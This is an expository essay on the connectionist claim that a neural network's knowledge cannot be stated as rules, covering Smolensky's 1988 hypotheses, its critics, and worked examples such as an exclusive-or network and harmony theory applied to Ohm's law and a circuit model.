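# The connectionist thesis that a neural network's knowledge cannot be stated as rules

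## What does it mean to say that a network's knowledge is not made of rules?

Connectionism is an approach to explaining thinking with artificial neural networks, which are collections of simple processors joined by connections of varying strength. In the 1980s and 1990s, several of its defenders, among them the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, held that a network's knowledge lies in its connection strengths, and that nobody can restate it fully and exactly as rules in the concepts people ordinarily use. Their opponents, the classicists, took thinking to be the manipulation of structured symbols by rules, roughly as a computer program manipulates data. The two sides disagreed about whether a theory of the mind should be a body of rules or a set of equations, and they often meant different things by "rule".

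### Units, weights and training

A unit, also called a neuron, is a simple processor in a network that holds a single number, its activation. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that gives the connection's strength. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) defines the influence of unit i on unit j as the activation of i times the weight from i to j. Unit j adds up the influences that reach it and applies a simple function to the sum, such as "1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0". A positive weight therefore pushes the receiving unit's activation up, and a negative weight pushes it down. Input units take their activations from outside, output units hold the answer, and the hidden units in between represent neither the input nor the output.

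Most networks get their weights through training rather than having them set by hand. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the training method now known as backpropagation. Starting from small random weights, the training program presents an input, compares the network's output with the desired one, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the difference. The change to the weight from unit i to unit j is a small constant (the learning rate) times an error signal at j times the activation of i. At an output unit, the error signal is the desired activation minus the actual one, multiplied by the slope of the unit's activation function. A hidden unit has no desired activation, so the program takes the error signals of the units it feeds, multiplies each by the connecting weight, adds them up, and multiplies the total by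 the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. After hundreds or thousands of these corrections the outputs are usually right, but nobody has decided what the hidden units should stand for.

In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. Neural networks often learn distributed representations instead. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines these as representations in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. In one backpropagation experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to copy eight different inputs to eight outputs through only three hidden units, too few to give each input its own unit. The trained network gave the third input the hidden pattern 1, 1, 0 and the fourth 1, 1, 1. Its first hidden unit was fully on for three of the eight inputs and half on for two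 more, so that unit's activation alone does not identify the input.

The weights can overlap in the same way. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of a 1986 book, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton imagined four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell, with activations of +1 or −1 and sixteen connections from the sight units to the smell units. To link the sight of a rose to its smell, each weight is set to a quarter of the product of the two activations it joins. The sight of the rose then gives each smell unit four contributions, each a quarter of the correct activation, which add up to the correct value. A second set of weights, calculated in the same way for a steak, can be added to the first, weight by weight. If the two sights are uncorrelated, the contributions from the rose's share of the weights cancel when the steak is presented,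 and vice versa. The same sixteen weights store both memories, so the memory of the rose can't be assigned to any particular ones.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that networks can now have trillions of weights, but the basic idea of units joined by weighted links has not changed since the field began.

### Rules and symbols in a classical program

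The computer scientists Newell and Simon (1975) gave the classical picture its standard statement in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure, called an expression. A symbol system is a machine with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Some expressions designate processes, and the machine can interpret such an expression if it can carry out the process. This makes clear what it means for a program to contain a rule. The rule is stored in memory as an expression, which the machine reads and acts on. Newell and Simon conjectured that such a system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

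Psychologists wrote their theories in the same form. A production is a rule that pairs a condition with an action, and one of the examples that Anderson (1981) gave in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* comes to this:

> IF the goal is to form the plural of a noun,
> THEN say the noun with an "s" on the end.

A separate production handles "man" and "men", and it takes precedence over the general plural rule when both apply because its condition is more specific. Anderson also gave every production a strength that reflected how often it had been applied successfully. Rule systems and neural networks can therefore both use numbers, but the rules are written in terms of concepts such as "plural" and "noun", which a person would use to explain plurals to a child.

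Smolensky attributed this view to Newell and Simon, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor had argued in 1975 that all thinking takes place in a language of thought, an inner medium with its own grammar. Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003), in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, count this idea among the reasons early cognitive scientists accepted the symbolic approach so widely.

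The Parallel Distributed Processing group, the researchers around David Rumelhart and James McClelland who produced the 1986 book, gave a different account of learning. Other theorists, including Anderson, had assumed that a learner's goal is to formulate explicit rules. McClelland and colleagues assumed instead that learning is the acquisition of connection strengths that let a network act "as though it knew the rules". They thought that higher-level descriptions such as rules approximate what the units do, sometimes well enough to be useful but often not. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart were more cautious still in their chapter on distributed representations. They argued that distributed representations are better seen as one way of implementing production systems than as a rival to them, though the higher-level scheme may capture only the coarse features of the underlying mechanism.

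A network does follow a rule, since every unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function. Eliasmith and Bechtel contrast symbolic systems, which are governed by many different, explicitly encoded rules, with networks, which are governed by one or a few mathematical rules together with numerical parameters. The summing rule is the same whether the network forms plurals or recognises faces, and it doesn't mention nouns or facial features. Smolensky also noted that ordinary computers routinely simulate networks, using programs whose symbols stand for activations and weights. If any instruction counted as a rule, the connectionist thesis would be trivially false. A rule therefore has to be a statement, in a specified vocabulary, that a certain result follows if certain conditions hold, and the thesis then depends largely on which vocabulary that is.

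### A network small enough to read

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, so there are only four cases to check. A hidden unit, h1, comes on (takes the value 1) if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, and a second, h2, comes on if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. The output comes on if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5. All the weights are +1 except the one from h2 to the output, which is −1.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
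|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network computes exclusive or ("one or the other but not both"), which it could not do without hidden units. Suppose the inputs fed the output directly, with weights a and b and a threshold t. The output must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must come on for either input alone, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the output also comes on for both inputs together, when it should be off.

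This network's knowledge consists of six weights and three thresholds, and none of them is a statement about exclusive or. Yet anyone can write the rule down: the output is on if exactly one input is on, and off otherwise. The hidden units are just as easy to interpret, since h1 detects whether at least one input is on and h2 detects whether both are. In the terms of later research, "at least one" and "both" are features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, often as directions in its activations. The three working units form a circuit, which is a set of connected features or units that together carry out an identifiable computation, in this case exclusive or.

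Rumelhart and colleagues found that networks can learn the example's readable plan through training, without anyone designing it. They trained networks on a more general task, telling whether the number of active inputs is odd. One hidden unit came on for one or more active inputs, the next for two or more, and so on, with alternating positive and negative weights to the output. With two inputs, this is the network above. Training did not always produce this plan. In one run on exclusive or, after 558 passes through the four cases, the network had a single hidden unit that came on when neither input did and shut the output off; direct negative connections from the inputs shut the output off when both were on. A rule can therefore describe a network's behaviour correctly but misdescribe the steps inside it. "Exactly one" describes the behaviour of both networks equally well, but "at least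 one, but not both" describes the internal steps of only the network in the table.

### Four readings of the thesis

The claim that a network's knowledge is not made of rules could mean at least four things, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

The storage claim, which is the weakest, is that a network has no rules written down inside it. This is true of the little network, which has no expression for exclusive or and nothing that could read one. To refute the claim for another network, someone would have to find a stored encoding of the rule and machinery that uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can build nets that mimic a computer's circuits, so such networks are possible, and the storage claim is at best true of the networks people actually train. The claim could also hold even if a short rule perfectly described everything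 the network does.

The exactness claim is that rules in ordinary concepts describe a network only incompletely, informally or approximately. Smolensky defended a version of this for intuitive thinking. By his wording, a single description in everyday concepts that was complete, formal and precise would refute the claim for the network it described. The little network does not support the claim, because "exactly one input is on" covers every case without error. But its units switch between exactly 0 and 1, and the units that Rumelhart and colleagues trained did not. Their activation function reaches 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so they trained towards 0.1 and 0.9 and called these off and on. The rule for exclusive or is exact for such a network if 0.9 counts as "on" and approximate if the difference matters. Any fair test must therefore settle beforehand which differences in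 output count. The dispute continues, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) still describes networks as implementing symbol systems only approximately.

Someone who holds the compactness claim accepts that accurate rules exist but thinks they are too many or too long to be useful. A list of every combination of inputs with its output, one rule per line, exactly describes any network with a fixed response to on-or-off inputs. Two inputs need four lines, and three hundred need about 10 to the power 90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A short rule may still exist when the list is long: the odd-or-even task with three hundred inputs has a table of that size and a rule of one sentence. A description that people can read and use would refute the compactness claim for a given network if it had high fidelity, meaning that it nearly always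 gave the same output as the network. How short and how faithful the description must be is a matter of degree, and writers on both sides have rarely put a number on it.

The impossibility claim is the strongest. It holds that no rules over what the network represents, however long, describe its behaviour. The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson came close to it with a view they called representations without rules, on which networks have real representations that obey only graded, "soft" regularities. A list of the network's inputs and outputs doesn't by itself refute the claim, because the list's conditions are raw inputs and the claim concerns what the network represents. Suppose that two patterns of activity both represent a dog, and that small differences between them lead to different outputs. Then no rule that begins "if it represents a dog" will be exact, at any length. To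 refute the claim, one must show that, on some reasonable account of what the patterns represent, the same represented content always leads to the same result. Kenneth Aizawa argued in 1994 that, given any network and a description of what it represents, one can always supply hard rules at that level. Marcello Guarini replied in 2001 that rules manufactured in this way are beside the point for anyone who wants to model thinking. He may well be right, but if Aizawa's rules exist and the complaint is that they are no use to a psychologist, then the impossibility claim has been given up, and what remains to defend is much closer to the compactness claim.

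## What exactly did Smolensky claim in 1988?

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* appeared in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, a journal that prints long articles with short commentaries by other researchers and a response from the author. Smolensky used it to formulate a position and left others to argue that it was true. He thought that supporters of symbolic theories and connectionists were not addressing each other's views. The former treated networks as useful for early vision, or as fast parallel hardware for ordinary programs, while many connectionists wrote as if rules and logic had no place in psychology. He set out to give rules a place within a connectionist theory.

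### Two processors

Smolensky began with shared knowledge, such as the laws of physics or the rules of an organisation. Such knowledge has to be public, give the same result when different people apply it, and be usable by beginners with little experience. Sentences meet these needs well. A physics student who works through memorised instructions one at a time is doing roughly what a computer does when it runs a program, and Smolensky called the part of the mind that does this the conscious rule interpreter. He accepted symbolic models of it. The classical theory of computation formalises the kind of step-by-step instructions that people can follow reliably, so it fits people who are following instructions.

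Smolensky used the term "intuitive processor" for whatever produces behaviour that does not come from consciously applying rules. This behaviour included perception, practised movement, fluent speech, the expert's feel for a problem, and everything that animals do. An expert's knowledge is neither public nor wholly reliable, and it depends on long experience, so the reasons for writing shared knowledge down in sentences don't apply to it. Expert knowledge might still consist of rules, but anyone who thinks so needs a separate argument.

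Cognitive science had mostly assumed that intuition works by following rules. Smolensky called this assumption hypothesis 4 and rejected it. The syntactic half, 4a, says that the intuitive processor runs rules written in a language-like form, interpreting them one after another. The semantic half, 4b, says that the symbols in those rules refer to essentially the same concepts a person consciously uses to think about the task. Anderson's rule for plurals fits both halves because it pairs a condition with an action and uses the terms "noun" and "plural". Under hypothesis 4, a fluent speaker still runs such rules, only faster and without noticing.

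Smolensky offered no proof that hypothesis 4 is false. He listed connectionists' reasons for being unhappy with it: the artificial intelligence programs built on it were brittle, writing common sense as rules seemed impractical, and the hypothesis had provided almost no insight into how the brain represents knowledge. These are complaints about a research programme's results, and a classicist could reply that better rules would come. He described the motive for trying something else as a "hunch", and thought a substantial test of it was probably at least a decade away.

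### Hypotheses 8a, 8b and 8c

In place of 4a, Smolensky proposed hypothesis 8a. The state of the intuitive processor at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and a differential equation (an equation for how fast each number changes) governs what happens to the list. The weights are the fixed numbers in that equation, and they are the processor's knowledge. In a network that learns, a further equation changes the weights. In 2012 Smolensky, in the essay *Cognition*, gave a typical example for the activation a of unit k:

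> rate of change of a_k = −a_k + f(W_k1 a_1 + W_k2 a_2 + … + W_kn a_n), where f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here W_kj is the weight from unit j to unit k, and f maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. The term −a_k pulls the activation back towards 0, while the other term pushes it up. If the weighted sum stays at 2, the activation settles at f(2), which is about 0.88. Nothing in the equation refers to nouns or plurals or gives an instruction for handling them.

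Hypothesis 8a leaves open what the numbers represent. Some connectionists, notably a group at Rochester, built networks in which each unit stood for the kind of concept a word expresses. Smolensky thought that 8a could not work with such units for complex tasks like answering questions or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A symbolic program can use simple meanings, with one symbol for each concept, because it can perform operations of any complexity on its symbols. A network unit can do little more than add up its inputs and squash the sum into a limited range, so the meanings have to be complex instead. Under hypothesis 8b, a concept therefore has a distributed representation, and a single unit represents something finer than an ordinary concept. One of his examples, from a model of English verbs, is the phonetic feature "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

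Hypothesis 8c concerns how one concept's pattern affects another's. The equation relates units to units, so laws relating patterns to patterns have to be derived. This is easy in a purely linear network, where each unit just passes on its weighted sum, and the patterns provably obey laws of the same form as the units. With the squashing function f, this no longer holds. Two inputs of 1 that arrive together give f(2), or 0.88, whereas their separate effects, f(1) and f(1), add up to 1.46. A pattern's effect therefore depends on what else is active, and an analyst can usually calculate the interactions only approximately. Smolensky concluded that complete, formal and precise descriptions of the intuitive processor are "generally tractable" only at the subconceptual level.

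### "Complete, formal, and precise"

Smolensky accepted that people can describe a network in ordinary concepts, but he held that any such description of an intuitive process will fall short in at least one way, by being incomplete, informal or imprecise. Reading English aloud illustrates this claim.

An incomplete description covers only certain aspects of the processing. The rule that "ph" sounds like "f" may be correct, but it doesn't cover the other letters or how long a reader takes over a word. An informal description is qualitative. "Readers pronounce a strange word by analogy with familiar ones" applies to every strange word and is probably true, but nobody could calculate the pronunciation of a particular word from it. An imprecise description holds only up to some approximation or idealisation. A full set of spelling rules might be formal and cover every word, but fit only an ideal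 reader who has unlimited time and makes no mistakes. Smolensky classed theories of competence, which describe what a speaker knows rather than what the speaker does on a given occasion, as imprecise. His own example was a small network for reasoning about an electric circuit. The network is certain to obey the laws of circuits only if the problem is well posed and it has unlimited time.

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick objected in his commentary that the key terms needed defining. He added that a complete and precise formal description might not exist at any level, since real neurons probably implement every formal model only approximately. He thought it more important to ask which level offers the illuminating generalisations. Smolensky replied that both questions matter. If exact descriptions exist at the conceptual level, he argued, connectionists should be building networks that carry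 out symbolic programs. If they don't, connectionists have to work out afresh what memory or grammatical structure is in a network.

A more serious difficulty is that Smolensky's wording changes. In 8c, he wrote that complete, formal and precise descriptions are generally not *tractable* at the conceptual level. A few lines later, in the summary he called the subsymbolic hypothesis, he wrote that the intuitive processor "does not admit" such a description, dropping both "generally" and the idea of tractability. The difference matters because a description can exist without being tractable, like the table of 10 to the power 90 lines for a network with three hundred inputs. In their commentary, Dietrich and Fields complained that 8c itself turns a practical limit on calculation into a principle. They argued that, given the exact equations and a fixed list of which patterns represent which concepts,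 one could calculate the network's behaviour at the conceptual level as accurately as one liked, with enough time. Smolensky answered that they had ignored the word "tractable". He wrote that he was asking whether such accounts exist in a form that scientists can use to build models, make predictions and give explanations, not whether they exist in principle.

On that answer, 8c supports the compactness claim, that accurate rules in ordinary concepts may exist but nobody can work with them. The summary states the exactness claim, which excludes such rules at any length. Hypothesis 8a supports the storage claim, but only for intuition, because Smolensky expected that a network with a command of language could also memorise verbal rules and follow them. None of his formulations makes the impossibility claim. He assumed that exact laws hold over what the units represent, and his answer to Dietrich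 and Fields leaves room for exact laws over concepts too. But he added in brackets that the mapping from patterns to concepts is itself imprecise. If so, the fixed list that Dietrich and Fields asked for does not exist, and there is a separate argument for the stronger wording.

### The coffee example

That argument started from a suggestion by Pylyshyn. At a meeting in 1984 he had proposed a way to find a network's representation of coffee: take the representation of a cup with coffee and subtract the representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky tried this on an imaginary network, using features that he admitted were cruder than truly subconceptual ones. With 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, the subtraction looks like this:

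| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The remainder represents coffee as it is in a cup. Its curved sides come from the cup's shape, and "touching porcelain" involves both the coffee and the cup. Starting from a can with coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee would leave a different remainder each time. The tree, for example, has no hot liquid. The network therefore has a family of overlapping patterns for coffee rather than a single one. Because the patterns overlap, they have similar effects on the rest of the network, which treats coffee in much the same way across contexts. A symbolic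 program doesn't need this resemblance because its symbol for coffee is identical in every expression. According to Smolensky, a symbol's context in a symbolic system is the other symbols around it, whereas in a network the context changes the symbol's internal structure.

This is a problem for a rule such as "if there is coffee, expect a burnt smell", because somebody has to decide which members of the family count as coffee, and those that do may have slightly different effects. It is the article's best reason for thinking that exact rules over ordinary concepts don't exist, rather than that they are just too long to use. But it is a thought experiment with features Smolensky picked, so it shows how concepts could depend on context in a network without showing how far they do in a trained one. Smolensky wrote in his response that the features networks learn tend to depend on context much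 more than these. A classicist could also write one rule for coffee in cups and another for coffee in cans. If that worked, the rules would be exact again, and the remaining objection would be to their number.

### The comparison with physics

Smolensky still had to explain why rules describe people as well as they do. He compared symbolic and subsymbolic models to classical and quantum mechanics. In Newton's mechanics, rigid bodies have definite positions and speeds, but according to quantum theory no such bodies exist. Physicists still need Newton's laws because they have no other explanation for most everyday events. In his response, Smolensky turned this into a principle. If a lower-level theory implies that the laws of a higher-level theory hold to a certain accuracy in certain circumstances, then the higher-level theory gives real, though approximate, explanations of what happens in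 those circumstances.

The approximation improves as the system approaches a limit. Newton's laws, for example, emerge, loosely speaking, as masses become very large and speeds very small. Smolensky named several such limits for networks: the number of units or the strength of the connections grows without bound, the time for settling or learning does the same, or the overlap between stored patterns shrinks to zero. The memory for the smells of a rose and a steak, described earlier, illustrates the last of these. When the two sights are uncorrelated, the sight of the rose recalls its smell perfectly. If the sights instead agree on three of the four units, their overlap is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5, and each smell unit receives its correct value plus half the steak's value. Activations that should be 1 in size come out as 1.5 or 0.5, so the law "the sight of a rose brings back its smell", which is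 exact at zero overlap, holds only roughly.

Smolensky called his position limitivist for this reason. He expected the approximation to be good for conscious rule-following and rough for intuition. Physicists can derive the classical laws from the quantum ones in the appropriate limits, but Smolensky had comparable derivations only for small models. He hoped researchers would find a similar relation for the mind as a whole.

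It also explains why he could not accept that networks merely implement symbolic programs. Someone who runs a Lisp program can ignore the voltages in the computer's circuits, because the machine, described in the terms of the program, does exactly what the program specifies. If the brain's networks implemented mental rules in this way, the rules would be a complete, formal and precise description at the conceptual level, and 8c would be false. Smolensky said that this would be "a genuine defeat" for the research programme. In his view, the fact that computers and networks can simulate each other does not settle the dispute, because none of the symbols in a simulated network stands for a concept such as coffee. The classicist is right only if both halves of hypothesis 4 are true.

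He was just as unwilling to say that networks do away with symbols. Even if a speaker's knowledge is a huge mass of connection strengths, he wrote, the science of language should consist of "linguistically expressed laws, to the maximal extent possible". He held this view because he started from the premise that science is shared knowledge and needs statements that other people can check. He thought it "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level thought. He also warned against taking them for models of neurons, because they describe a subconceptual level between neurons and concepts.

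### Can theories at different levels conflict?

The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine thought this middle position was unstable. They argued that if symbolic and connectionist theories describe the mind at different levels, the theories are compatible and the network is an implementation of the symbolic theory. If the theories conflict, it is misleading to speak of levels and approximations.

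They first denied that finer meanings could distinguish the two kinds of theory. Phonologists build words out of units of sound that speakers are not conscious of, and their theories are as symbolic as any. They concluded that the difference must lie in the mechanism, since one kind of theory uses operations on structured symbols and the other uses numerical equations. But then it is hard to see how a symbolic theory could be approximately true. It might describe an ideal system whose hardware sometimes misbehaves, or one part of a larger system, and in both cases the operations on symbols really take place. If they do not, the theory gets only the inputs and outputs right, and its explanations are "fantasy". Likewise, the structure in the coffee pattern either helps to explain what the network does, in which case the network implements a symbolic process, or is an accident.

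Smolensky answered that they had assumed what he denied, namely that a network either implements symbols exactly or has no use for them. He called this the Extremist Fallacy, and pointed out that other commentators had committed it in both directions: one took him for an eliminativist and another for an implementationalist. The coffee patterns are alike without being identical, and their likeness is part of the reason why the network behaves as it does. That seems a sufficient reply to the dilemma, because an approximate regularity can explain something, as it does in the case of the rose. How much it explains depends on the derivations that he did not yet have. (The philosopher Stephen Stich preferred a comparison with caloric, the heat fluid that scientists once believed in, and concluded that if connectionist models prove superior, mental symbols do not exist either.)

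Smolensky conceded more about phonology. He agreed that how fine-grained the meanings are is independent of the type of computation, and said he had deliberately left aside theories that apply symbolic rules to fine-grained features. He considered that approach too unconstrained to argue with, because a Lisp simulation of a network would be an instance of it. This narrows the thesis a good deal, since Hypothesis 8 could be entirely true even if exact rules, in a vocabulary finer than everyday concepts, described everything a network does.

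In the 2012 essay, Smolensky narrowed the claim further, allowing that the function a network computes may have a "perfectly precise description" in meaningful symbols, although the process that computes it does not. For example, a symbolic grammar could specify a native speaker's syntax, while only the weights describe what happens in the speaker's head. An exact rule for a network's outputs would not refute this version. A critic would have to show that the steps inside the network match the steps of the rule, as they do in only one of the two exclusive-or networks described earlier. Griffiths and colleagues similarly hold that symbolic explanations can be useful for stating what problem a system solves even if subsymbolic ones are right about how it solves it. They also note that developers train modern networks to approximate symbolic systems such as computer code and mathematics. Hypotheses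 4 and 8 still conflict over how the mind works when it isn't consciously following rules, though Antony and Levine would presumably have said that no dispute remained.

### McCarthy's challenge

In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, McCarthy (1987) accepted that a subsymbolic level was worth exploring but found it "somewhat implausible" that the networks of the day would model it. McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, was working on the opposite conjecture, that even creativity can be programmed with symbols. He did not argue for that conjecture in his commentary, and Smolensky had not argued for his either. The commentary was about what networks can know, however they learn it.

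McCarthy's main example was a network that Smolensky and others had built from people's descriptions of rooms. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, it infers that the room also contains a coffee cup and no fireplace. Each of its forty features is a property of a single room. McCarthy pointed out that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, and the network cannot represent "between". Adding that relation would mean replacing the network with a new one. He said the network lacked elaboration tolerance, the capacity of a representation to take in further kinds of fact.

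The printed version of the commentary added a case about reading. NETtalk, a network with 20,000 weights, had learned through long training to turn written English into speech. An English speaker who is told that Q stands for "ch" and X for "sh" in Chinese names can use the information immediately, and it is hard to believe that thousands of connections have just readjusted.

Smolensky conceded the point about rooms. He said researchers were giving networks only the minimum representational power needed for each task, and had to scrap them when the task grew. He argued that networks could in principle represent relations by using features that combine a role with whatever fills it. He developed this idea into tensor product representations.

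Smolensky explained the Chinese names with the same two processors. The speaker memorises the new rule as a sentence, which the network stores as a pattern of activity that it can later reinstate. The intuitive processor handles ordinary English words by itself. When a name begins with Q, the intuitive processor doesn't settle quickly on a pronunciation, so the slower rule interpreter has time to retrieve the sentence and apply it. With practice, the weights adjust until the speaker no longer needs the rule. If this account is right, speakers should at first be aware of using the rule, and other conscious tasks should interfere with it. They should also make many more mistakes with a rule about T and K, because the intuitive processor would pronounce those letters in the English way before the rule could be applied. The account requires a network that can store a sentence after one exposure,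 and Smolensky said that nobody yet knew whether his proposal for this would work.

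## How can a network obey a rule that it does not contain?

Smolensky's comparison with physics requires networks in which exact rules emerge from numerical processing as conditions approach an ideal. He had one such network, the small one that reasons about an electric circuit, and a mathematical theory of how it works. Both treat knowledge as a large set of constraints that can outweigh one another.

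### Weights as soft constraints

Smolensky interpreted every connection in a network as a soft constraint, which is a condition with a numerical strength that other conditions can outweigh. A positive weight from unit a to unit b means "if a is active, b should be active too", a negative weight means that b should be inactive if a is active, and the size of the weight is the strength of the constraint. A program can apply hard rules one at a time because each has consequences by itself, but conclusions follow only from the whole set of soft constraints, since the others may override any one of them.

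*Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, illustrates this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people see as facing either left or right. The network has eight units for each interpretation. Each unit stands for a hypothesis about one corner of the drawing, such as "this is the lower left corner of the front face". It has positive weights to the units for three neighbouring corners in the same interpretation, and negative weights to two units in the other interpretation, one that reads the same corner differently and one that gives the same label to a different corner. The drawing gives every unit a small positive input. A program then picks units one at a time and moves each one's activation towards 1 if its total input is positive and towards 0 if it is negative.

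Sixteen on-or-off units have 65,536 possible states, yet with weak input the network almost always finished with one interpretation fully on and the other fully off. This can be explained with a score that measures how well a state satisfies the constraints. For each pair of units, the score includes the product of their activations and the weight between them, and for each unit it includes the input times the activation. John Hopfield showed in 1982 that if the weights are the same in both directions and units change one at a time, the network raises this score until it reaches a peak, though not necessarily the highest one. With strong input, the network sometimes settled on an impossible cube with two front faces.

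### The harmony function

*Information Processing in Dynamical Systems* (Smolensky, 1986) developed a version of this idea called harmony theory, which also assigns a probability to every state. The network has two layers. Units in one layer represent the features of a situation, with +1 for true and −1 for false. Each unit in the other layer, called a knowledge atom, stands for a fragment of a possible situation and is either active (1) or inactive (0). An atom specifies + for some features and − for others, and leaves the rest open. Someone poses a problem by fixing the known features, and the network fills in the others.

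The harmony H of a state, meaning one choice of values for all the features and atoms, is:

> H = the sum, over all active atoms, of strength × (match − κ)

The match is the number of features on which the atom agrees with the current situation, minus the number on which it disagrees, divided by the number it specifies. It ranges from −1 to 1. The strength reflects how often the atom's pattern occurs. Activating an atom raises the harmony only if its match exceeds the constant κ (kappa). At κ = 0, more than half of the specified features must agree, and at κ = 0.5, more than three quarters must. If no atom specifies more than n features, any κ between 1 − 2/n and 1 requires a perfect match.

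The probability of a state is proportional to e^(H/T), where H is the state's harmony and T is a positive number called the computational temperature. Smolensky used an exponential because when two networks have no connections between them, their harmonies add, but their probabilities should multiply because the networks are independent. Exponentials are the only continuous functions that turn sums into products. When T is high, states with high and low harmony are almost equally probable. As T falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the states with the highest harmony.

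The network reaches these probabilities through many small random choices. A unit adds up its weighted inputs to find I, the harmony it would gain by taking the value 1, and takes that value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−I/T)). The unit sometimes makes the worse choice, which lets the network leave a low peak of harmony. The program starts at a high temperature T and gradually lowers it. Smolensky proved that if the cooling is slow enough, the probability that the network ends in a state of maximum harmony approaches 1.

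### Ohm's law in six knowledge atoms

Ohm's law says that voltage equals current times resistance. Suppose that each of the three quantities either goes up or goes down. Of the eight combinations, the law excludes the two in which resistance and current both move one way and voltage moves the other. Let the other six be the knowledge atoms, each with a strength of 1, and let κ be 0.5. Each atom specifies three features, so any κ above 1/3 requires a perfect match.

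We now fix resistance and current as "up" and leave the voltage open. The table shows what an atom adds to the harmony if it is active, and how many of the six atoms are in each position under the two possible answers.

| Features on which the atom disagrees | Match | Match − κ | Atoms if voltage is up | Atoms if voltage is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −0.167 | 2 | 3 |
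| 2 | −1/3 | −0.833 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Each atom can be active or inactive, so each answer covers 64 states, and its probability is proportional to the sum of e^(H/T) over all of them. This sum is a product with one factor for each atom, 1 + e^(c/T), where c is the atom's value of match − κ. The 1 stands for the inactive atom and the exponential for the active one. At T = 1, the factors for the four rows are 2.649, 1.846, 1.435 and 1.223:

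> Voltage up: 2.649 × 1.846² × 1.435² × 1.223 = 22.7
> Voltage down: 1.846³ × 1.435³ = 18.6
> Probability of "voltage down": 18.6/(22.7 + 18.6) = 45%

At T = 0.1, the factors are 149.4, 1.189, 1.0002 and almost exactly 1:

> Voltage up: 149.4 × 1.189² × 1.0002² = 211.3
> Voltage down: 1.189³ × 1.0002³ = 1.68
> Probability of "voltage down": 1.68/(211.3 + 1.68) = 0.8%

At the higher temperature the network hardly follows Ohm's law, and at the lower one it violates the law about once in 127 times. Nothing in the network forbids the illegal answer, but no atom matches it, so its harmony is at most 0, reached when every atom is inactive, while the legal answer can reach 0.5. The probability of the illegal answer is exactly zero only in the limit as the temperature T goes to zero.

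In the same network, a new constraint can cancel an old conclusion. If we add a seventh atom for the illegal pattern "resistance up, current up, voltage down", with a strength of 2, the illegal answer can reach a harmony of 2 × 0.5 = 1. At T = 0.1, its probability rises from 0.8% to 99.4%, although all six original atoms are still there. In deductive logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Inference without this guarantee is called nonmonotonic, and Smolensky considered nonmonotonicity a basic property of reasoning with soft constraints.

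### The electric-circuit model

In *A Parallel Model of Sequential Problem Solving*, Riley and Smolensky (1984) applied the method to a circuit with a battery and two resistors in series. They asked the network what happens when the second resistance goes up while the first resistance and the battery's voltage stay the same. The correct answer is that the total resistance goes up, the current goes down, the voltage across the first resistor goes down, and the voltage across the second goes up.

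The network represents the circuit with seven quantities: three resistances, three voltages and the current. Each quantity has two feature units, one for whether it changes and one for the direction, for a total of fourteen units. Five equations govern the circuit. Ohm's law applies to each resistor and to the whole circuit, the resistors' voltages add up to the battery's, and their resistances add up to the total. Each equation relates three quantities that can go up, go down or stay the same, and it allows 13 of the 27 combinations. Instead of training the network, the designers made an atom for every allowed combination, 65 in all, and gave each a strength of 1.

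During a run, the program lowered T from 4.0 to 0.25 and raised κ to 0.75, updating each of the 79 units about 500 times. With κ at 0.75, an atom that matches perfectly adds 0.25 to the harmony and any other atom lowers it. The correct answer perfectly matches one atom for each equation, so it reaches 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, the highest harmony possible. An answer that breaks one law can reach 1.0 at most. The network answered correctly in 28 of 30 runs.

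Riley and Smolensky compared it with a small production system, which solves the problem in four steps:

1. The second resistance is up and the first is the same, so the total resistance is up.
2. The total resistance is up and the battery's voltage is the same, so the current is down.
3. The current is down and the first resistance is the same, so the first voltage is down.
4. The first voltage is down and the battery's voltage is the same, so the second voltage is up.

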